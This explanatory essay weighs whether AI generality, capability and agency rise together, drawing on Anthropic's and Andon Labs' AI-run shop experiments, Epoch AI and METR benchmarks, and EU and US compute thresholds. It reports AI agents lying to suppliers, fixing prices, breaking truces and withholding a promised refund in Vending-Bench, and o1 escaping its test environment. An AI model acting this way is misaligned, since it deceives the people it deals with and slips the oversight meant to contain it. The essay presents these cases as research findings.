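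A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, was also added as chief executive and was supposed to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole price of a sale. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, so Cash had much the same weaknesses as Claudius.

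People could still talk the agents into bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were enthusiastic until somebody told them a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the shop in their newsroom. They persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

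Andon Labs later opened a real store in San Francisco, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna with $100,000 to spend. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes press reports, says that about $60,000 was left five months later. Sales were far too low to cover even the cost of running the AI. Some of Luna's failures look like a lack of ability, such as repeatedly mistaking an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. The losses are harder to interpret, because many new shops lose money in their first months and a reporter's visit offers no comparison with a similar shop run by a human.

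Claudius had much more trouble with determined customers than with the work itself. This does not show that Claude models will always be too kind-hearted to do well in business.

### What success shows

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the shop, Vending-Bench. In the current version, an agent manages the business for a simulated year, and the reported score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, while the next best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached about $5,478. Opus 4.6 also fixed prices, lied in negotiations, and promised a customer a $3.50 refund that it then decided not to pay.

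Success is better evidence about an agent's ability than failure. An agent that makes a profit over a simulated year can at least do so with that scaffold, unless it was lucky or found a flaw in the simulation. Five runs help to rule out luck. A failure doesn't set an upper limit on the agent's ability, because a different prompt or tool might bring out more.

Success is weaker evidence about goals. A fixed rule can succeed without pursuing anything, as a vending machine with well-chosen prices would. Even when an agent pursues a goal, its success doesn't show where the goal came from. BusinessDay reports that Andon Labs told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. An agent devoted to money and one devoted to following instructions would both have tried to get rich. Testers could tell them apart by changing the instruction, for example by asking the agent to give all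 its stock away, and seeing whether it still tried to make a profit.

How an agent succeeds tells an observer more than the final balance does. Later models provide several examples.

- Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's supplies. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other simulated businesses, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.
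- Claude Opus 5 made up rival quotes and broke 11 truces with competitors, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements anyway.

A model that chooses a lie because of the price it will get is showing agency in the sense used here. Opus 5 also went back to proposing cartels after identifying a reason not to. Such behaviour is much stronger evidence of goal pursuit than a high balance alone. But the testers supplied the goal, and the lies were told in a simulation, where they cheated no real people. The behaviour therefore doesn't show that the same models would start a cartel in a real market, or that they would seek profit if nobody asked them to.

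A lower score can also be a sign of better behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models, took part in price cartels less often and showed none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the company had found before. The model probably earned less because it had given up some profitable methods, not because it was worse at business. If so, the formula of Everitt and colleagues would give it a goal-directedness score below 1, because it was no longer using all its abilities to make money. They make the same point about people, who generally think it is good to make money but not by fraud.

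## Whether the three properties rise together as models improve

Claude Opus 4.8's restraint in the simulated shop suggests that newer models aren't always more ruthless. Yet many arguments about future AI rest on the assumption that generality, capability and agency rise together, which would mean that better models should also be more determined.

The word "agency" in these arguments often covers both skill at agent tasks, which is a kind of capability, and the tendency to pursue goals. It helps to ask separately whether models that improve on one kind of task also improve on others, whether skill at agent tasks rises with general skill, and whether the tendency to pursue goals rises with either. Researchers have many test scores but very little data on the tendency to pursue goals.

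### Scores on different tests

The research group Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of 17 benchmarks for language models. This is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI's notes on its method give the last two figures the other way round. So a model's rank in mathematics is good evidence about its rank in coding.

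It is weaker evidence that skill in mathematics brings skill in coding, because newer models tend to be better at everything. With n models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's ranks on the two benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each cover three old models and three new ones. Every new model beats every old one on both, but within each generation the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders. The differences in rank are then 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. Yet within each generation it is −1.

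Epoch AI warns about this effect. Its data on one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 is more likely to rank its models differently from other benchmarks.

### One main dimension and a weak second one

Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first is the sum on which the models differ most. Each later sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

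When two benchmarks are on the same scale and have a correlation of r, the first principal component is the total of the two scores, which measures how good a model is overall and accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation. The second is the difference between the scores, which measures which test suits the model better and accounts for the remaining (1 − r)/2. If r is 0.73, the total accounts for 86.5% of the variation and the difference for 13.5%.

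In Epoch AI's data, the component that accounts for about half the variation works much like a total score, since all its weights are positive and the 12 largest lie between 0.19 and 0.30. The next component has positive weights on tests in which a model operates software, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSUniverse (0.37), and negative weights on a test of video understanding (−0.35), a test of predicting where a ball will land (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark (−0.26). That tier has a positive weight in the main component, so models that are better overall tend to be better at hard mathematics too. But among models of similar overall strength, those that do best at agent tasks tend to do worse at it.

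Anthropic made the five models with the highest scores on this weaker component, and OpenAI made the five with the lowest. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It was only slightly larger than the components that random data would produce, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores, so the component could be partly noise.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

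This matters for safety because, if the link between the properties is contingent, a developer could improve a model's scientific ability without improving its skill at long tasks with tools. If the link is deep, that skill would improve too, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if all skills improved together. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill is evidence for the deep world, because it reportedly came from training in coding and reasoning rather than security. A better test would use a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training, but outsiders don't know what that training contained.

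### How many abilities there are

Researchers have disagreed about how many abilities underlie the scores. In 2023, David Ilić found a single general factor in language models' results, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method of evaluation, attributes such disagreements to the narrow selection of benchmarks and to models changing every few months. An ability that nearly all the models in a sample have, or nearly all lack, can't account for differences between them, so the analysis won't find it. Hardly any model in 2023 could complete long tasks with tools, so studies from that year had little chance of finding an agent factor.

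The ADeLe Team's method rates how much of each ability a question demands, using a fixed list of 18 abilities, and then predicts which questions a model will get right. On kinds of task the method had not seen, it could distinguish a question a model answered correctly from one the model answered incorrectly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

A September 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index uses four abilities instead of one and does separate out an agent ability. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark roughly as

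score = g + (1 − g) · S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

The a's are the model's four abilities, the w's measure how much the benchmark draws on each, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the sum inside it is zero.

Suppose one model has a knowledge ability of 2 and an agent ability of 0, and another has the reverse. On a quiz that tests only knowledge, with difficulty 1 and no credit for guessing, the first model scores 73% and the second 27%. On an equally hard test of agent work, the scores swap. A single index would give both models the same score.

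The four abilities found in the data were solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent work, and answering older benchmark questions. By the end of August 2026, the leading models were ahead of every group of human experts in scientific knowledge, though those tests mostly reward broad recall. They were about level with skilled generalists at agent work, and had probably passed the average person but not experts at puzzles. Nobody had tested the newest models on the older questions.

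These results rest on only 6% of the possible scores, an average of about six per model or human group. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different abilities. The analysts therefore assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each release in a model family is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of ten runs settled on a second solution that fitted the scores equally well but placed the human groups much lower on the agent ability. Whether models have caught up with people at agent work depends on which solution is right.

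The assumption about model families also makes the analysis a poor test of whether the abilities rise together, because it slightly raises the estimates for each new release. There is better evidence that a separate agent ability exists, although an analysis with three abilities and the same assumptions did not give a stable answer either.

Even a well-measured agent ability might not be specific to agents. A rough grouping of 27 benchmarks, according to which models do well on them, put chess puzzles in the same group as tests of office work, website building and command-line tasks. All of these require several steps of reasoning, and the models that do well on them may have that ability in common.

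### METR's time horizons

The most widely used measure of skill at agent tasks comes from METR, the organization that tracks time horizons. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person three hours.

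A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task near that length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

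| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | About a working week |

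The figures for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, except Opus 4.5's, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information. It isn't strictly comparable with the earlier rows because it postdates METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal also reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by about ten in a year.

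The individual time-horizon figures are uncertain. At the start of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR (2026) also estimated that one change to its statistical method might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

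The trend in METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

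A steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability grows steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises with length above 30 minutes. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

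### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check most of the answers, so they suit reinforcement learning well. Models may therefore have improved at these tasks partly because developers could train for them, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

The November update included work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored AI-designed tests of AI models and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year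 earlier.

Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Some forecasters convert a model's score on Epoch AI's index into a METR time horizon, which assumes that general skill predicts agent skill. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the results with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks their own staff assign. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion may still be accurate for METR's tasks, but the comparison suggests that it greatly overstates how much real work a model can finish, because real work is messier and depends on knowledge missing from the task description.

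General skill and agent skill have risen together, but not in a fixed ratio, and models are better at well-defined tasks than at vague ones.

### The tendency to pursue goals

None of these scores shows whether models are becoming more inclined to pursue goals, because a model can score higher by making fewer mistakes at each step. The testers also supply the goal, both in METR's tests and in the simulated shop.

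*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

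These incidents show initiative, but they don't show that the tendency to pursue goals increases with capability. Finding a way out of a test environment is difficult, and a weaker model with the same tendency would have failed. Such incidents should therefore become more common as models improve, even if the tendency stays the same.

Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score avoids this problem because it allows for differences in ability. But they tested only eight models from early 2025, and only on stacking blocks, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Hägele and colleagues' work on scattered errors doesn't establish one either, because the effect of model size was mixed.

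Ruthlessness in the simulated shop seems to rise and fall between releases, since Opus 5 returned to the kind of tricks that Opus 4.8 had mostly stopped using. Changes in Anthropic's training could produce this pattern, but a steady rise in ruthlessness with capability would not. Ruthlessness is also only one sign of goal pursuit, since a model that runs the shop honestly can be just as determined.

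Researchers could test the tendency more directly by running successive models from one developer in the same scaffold and measuring each model's general skill, its time horizon, and how fully it uses its skill towards a goal. They could also count how often each model keeps pursuing a goal after someone withdraws it. If persistence rose with skill across several developers with different training methods, the claim that better models are more driven would be much stronger.

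### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The three properties could also rise together because people want them to, even if no single ability underlies them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known argument of this kind. He argues that AIs that only advise people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act for themselves, and that this puts pressure on the people who build and buy AIs to choose agents.

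The economic half of the argument gets stronger as models improve. Suppose a tool takes one minute to draft something and a person takes nine minutes to check it and act on it. Making the tool ten times as fast reduces the total from ten minutes to 9.1, while letting the original tool act unchecked reduces it to one. As the tool gets better and faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay. Anthropic expects human review to hold up its own programming if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

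The other half of the argument is that agents learn more because they can choose which examples to study and which experiments to run, whereas a system trained on a fixed dataset cannot. Critics reply that training on a huge, fixed body of text is still an extremely efficient way to turn computing power into ability, so most of an agent's intelligence may come from a predictor inside it. They add that choosing training examples falls far short of acting freely in the world.

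In Eric Drexler's model of AI services, general ability might grow without general agents. Many systems would each do a bounded job and hand over the result, and some of those jobs would be to develop new systems. To build a bridge, for example, one service might propose designs, another calculate loads and a third estimate costs, while engineers choose between the options. Together the services could handle almost any task, but none of them would spend years trying to get the bridge built.

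Drexler's model is a claim about what is possible and useful, so the existence of agents doesn't refute it. He didn't claim that nobody would build agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing of concerns about them that "their importance is assumed, not debated". His model would be hard to defend if bounded systems couldn't compete.

### What companies had built by late 2026

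Branwen's economic prediction has held up well for language models. Anthropic says its staff copied snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then used agents that edited files themselves, and by 2026 used agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity.

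Some evidence also supports the claim about learning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report which found that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how to use a weak model to supervise a strong one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

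The agents ran experiments that help people build the next model, which could just as well be a forecasting program as an agent. This is a different kind of learning from the one Branwen described.

Specialized systems fit Drexler's model better. AlphaFold and the weather models have improved repeatedly without becoming agents. Their users want a structure or a forecast, which the system can supply without acting on anything.

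But these systems remain narrow, and general ability has not come from combining thousands of them. Epoch AI says that models trained simply to predict text overtook the specialized programs that had led at language tasks. It names Cursor's Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, and OpenAI's Codex series as prominent specialized models, but says general-purpose models dominate the market. Codex is also an agent that works through programming tasks, so specialized models can face the same pressure to act as agents that general models do.

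Agents that delegate to other agents look a little like Drexler's services, because each helper gets a limited job and hands back a result. But the helper is limited by its instructions, and the same model could do any of the other jobs. General agents that operate specialized biological tools are another mixture, in which the tools provide the narrow skill and the agent does the planning.

The pressure towards agency seems to vary with what customers are buying. A farmer who buys a rain forecast has no use for a weather model that takes actions. A company that pays for working software needs a programmer or a model to write it, run it, find the errors and try again, which means pursuing a goal over many steps.

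## What legal and company thresholds measure

Regulators have to decide whether a weather model needs the same scrutiny as a general agent. Governments and AI companies usually make such decisions with thresholds that trigger extra duties when a system crosses them. Few of these thresholds measure generality, capability or agency directly. Most legal thresholds count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for a property that is harder to measure, so compute thresholds can cover systems that lack the property and miss systems that have it.

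### General-purpose models in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. But the Act lists no tasks and sets no standard of competence, so a developer can't tell from the definition alone which models qualify.

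The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission decided that a precise list of tasks wasn't feasible, but that providers could estimate training compute fairly easily. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

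A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The figure therefore reflects a model's size and how much data it has processed, but not what the data were about. That is why the test also looks at the output. The Commission reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

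The guidelines apply the test to a series of imaginary models, most of them trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Does it meet the test? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Plays chess or video games | No, because it can't generate language, images or video from text | No |
| Models the weather | No, for the same reason | No |
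| Transcribes speech | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can do nothing else |
| Writes songs from text prompts | Yes, because it generates sung words | No, if it can do nothing else |

The chess and weather models fail the test only because of the kind of output they produce. If the Commission had relied on compute alone, a large enough successor to AlphaZero would have met it. The test misclassifies the transcription model, which meets it despite doing a single job, so the Commission goes back to the definition. Under that definition, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP still counts if it turns out to be broadly competent. The test mainly determines which developers need to explain how they classify their models. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

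A model can fall outside the definition of general-purpose AI and still be dangerous. By the formula above, training the largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 22 times the threshold, but the model's output is DNA, so it doesn't meet the definition. The classification is correct because Evo 2 is narrow, but a narrow model may still be worth regulating. Specialists worry about biological design tools in particular.

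The Act also regulates narrow systems, but according to their use. It places the strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that serves as a safety component in a product. Amendments in 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

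### Measuring generality with four scores

Training compute can't distinguish a transcription model from a chatbot, so an obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published it, but outside experts wrote it and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The framework first excludes any system that can't take instructions for new tasks, which removes Stockfish before any testing.

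They then keep the four of 14 cognitive abilities they consider most relevant: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They score these using the ADeLe Team's ratings of what each question demands. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. When they test one ability, they leave out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a failure at hard arithmetic isn't counted as a failure to understand the question.

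Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the levels against people, so that one person in 10 can solve a problem at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 volunteers, so the researchers propose testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

The last step turns four scores into one. The candidates are three kinds of average:

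arithmetic = (a + b + c + d) / 4

geometric = (a · b · c · d)^(1/4)

harmonic = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The table compares four of the real models in the study with two made-up ones. One made-up model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the other scores 4 on everything.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven: 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Even: 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
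| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |

With a threshold of 4, the uneven model passes by the arithmetic mean and fails by the other two. The arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, while the harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score. Burden and colleagues think the arithmetic mean may be reasonable, because it is the simplest and the real models scored so evenly that all three averages were nearly the same. But the real models were all language models, which learn from similar data in similar ways. The choice of average matters most for unusual systems, such as a superb mathematical reasoner that can barely follow a story, and people are also likely to argue about how general such systems are.

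The choice of threshold changes the results far more. Burden and colleagues say that a threshold of 4.0 would pick out the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's averages are slightly below 4. Llama 3.1 also fails at that level, while the much smaller DeepSeek model passes. All three could discuss almost any subject. They differ here in how hard a problem they can solve, so the "generality" score largely measures capability.

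The same problem would affect people. If researchers calibrated the scale as proposed, a threshold of 4 would require the ability to solve problems that only one person in 10,000 can solve. Most people would fall below it, though a typical adult can do a wide range of things. A lower threshold would avoid this but would also include weak models, which Burden and colleagues warn would make the category less meaningful.

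Planning and acting is one of the 14 abilities but not one of the four. A model gets the same score whether its users chat with it or run it for hours in a scaffold, unless the testers include the scaffold in the test. The study leaves policymakers to decide which tools a model should have during the test.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The Act adds heavier duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The duties include safety evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is therefore a proxy for capability, and it applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

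According to the European Commission, a provider whose model crosses this line must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model isn't among the most capable or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. It can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce all these duties with fines, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

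The criteria for designation in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also mentions the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. EU law therefore considers autonomy and action space, but only as part of an overall judgement, with no numerical threshold for either. The autonomy criterion is hard to apply to a model, because autonomy also depends on how the model is deployed. Regulators would have to ask how much autonomy a model can handle, or how much its customers give it.

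Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available way to pick out models for further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. These are good reasons to use compute as a filter, but weaker reasons to let it decide on its own which models are dangerous. The EU's procedure for contesting the presumption fits the use of compute as a filter.

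A fixed number is a poor way to identify "the most advanced" models, because the most advanced models keep changing. The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Commission has both the power and the duty to adjust the threshold when technology changes. Until it does, the threshold will cover more and more models that are well behind the leaders, and their providers will have to spend time arguing that their models don't belong in the category.

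Verification is also less settled in practice than in principle. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. The newsletter also reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. The compute threshold helps decide which companies have to answer such questions, but the questions are about how the models behave.

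Two other studies for the Joint Research Centre propose replacing or supplementing the figure. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks, compare the total with a reference model's and update the method every six months. They would choose the weights by principal component analysis, as Epoch AI did. This measures capability more directly and allows the threshold to change over time. But the benchmarks they name as examples consist of exam-style questions and short programming problems, so a model that lagged on exam questions but led at long tasks could fall below the threshold.

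Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, objects that high capability doesn't always mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack. He proposes a second trigger based on tests of harmful behaviour. Regulators would limit the cost by running the expensive tests only on models above some capability line or meant for high-risk uses. These tests would come closest to measuring what a model tends to do. They are still immature, especially for manipulation, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may comply after somebody trains the refusals away.

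### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set compute thresholds for reporting to the government of 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second threshold combined compute with domain. A narrow model needs far less compute than a chatbot to become very good at its subject, so the general threshold alone would miss it.

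The biological threshold roughly measured how much a model might have learned about biology, but the danger depends on which part it learned. The threshold would have covered the largest Evo 2, which the EU's test for general-purpose models leaves out. It would also have covered a model of the same size trained only on plant genes, which is presumably less worrying, and missed small specialized tools such as the virus-mutation predictor EVEscape, which took a tiny fraction of 10²³ FLOP to train.

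California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and designed for general use. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. So the law covers only general models, and it uses compute as a proxy for capability and revenue as a measure of who can afford to comply.

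The revenue condition does not measure what the model can do. A laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model and still avoid the heaviest duties until its revenue was high enough, though it would have some duties. A large company whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model would have all the duties.

SB 53 addresses agency in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must consider these dangers, but whether a model pursues goals has no bearing on whether the law covers it. A non-agentic system like Bengio's Scientist AI would be a frontier model if trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, just as a coding agent would.

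New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, covers large frontier developers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028. Auditors can examine tests, safeguards and incidents, so they could find evidence about agency that a compute figure doesn't provide. But the audits apply only to developers that already meet the threshold.

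A federal executive order of June 2026 relies instead on a classified test of cyber ability. According to Lawfare's October 2026 account, the order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. The test directly measures capability in one domain, whatever the model cost to train, so it can catch a small, efficient model that the state laws would miss.

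The order's test would also miss a model that is excellent at guiding someone through making a pathogen but poor at hacking. The result will depend on the scaffold and on how long the testers let the model run, as the UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Because the test is classified, outside researchers can't check whether its threshold is sensible, though publishing it would help developers train for it and attackers learn from it.

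### Computation after training

One objection to all the compute thresholds is that developers and users can improve a model without much more training. *The Limits of Thresholds* (Cohere, 2024) cites growing evidence that more training compute doesn't necessarily bring more risk. Cohere sells language models and so has an interest in lighter rules, but several later developments support part of its case.

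Further training is the easiest of these to deal with. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training. The EU also counts compute used before release to improve a model's abilities. But the European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Far less compute can change a model's behaviour. The training on insecure code that made models express a desire to harm people used a few thousand examples.

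Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. The small DeepSeek model in the table above learned this way and beat a model with almost 30 times as many parameters. A compute threshold may apply to such a model only if regulators count the compute used to produce the larger model's outputs.

No training threshold can count the computation that people use when they run a model. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters works through 100 million tokens, the largest allowance in the UK institute's hacking tests. Then

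compute for one attempt ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

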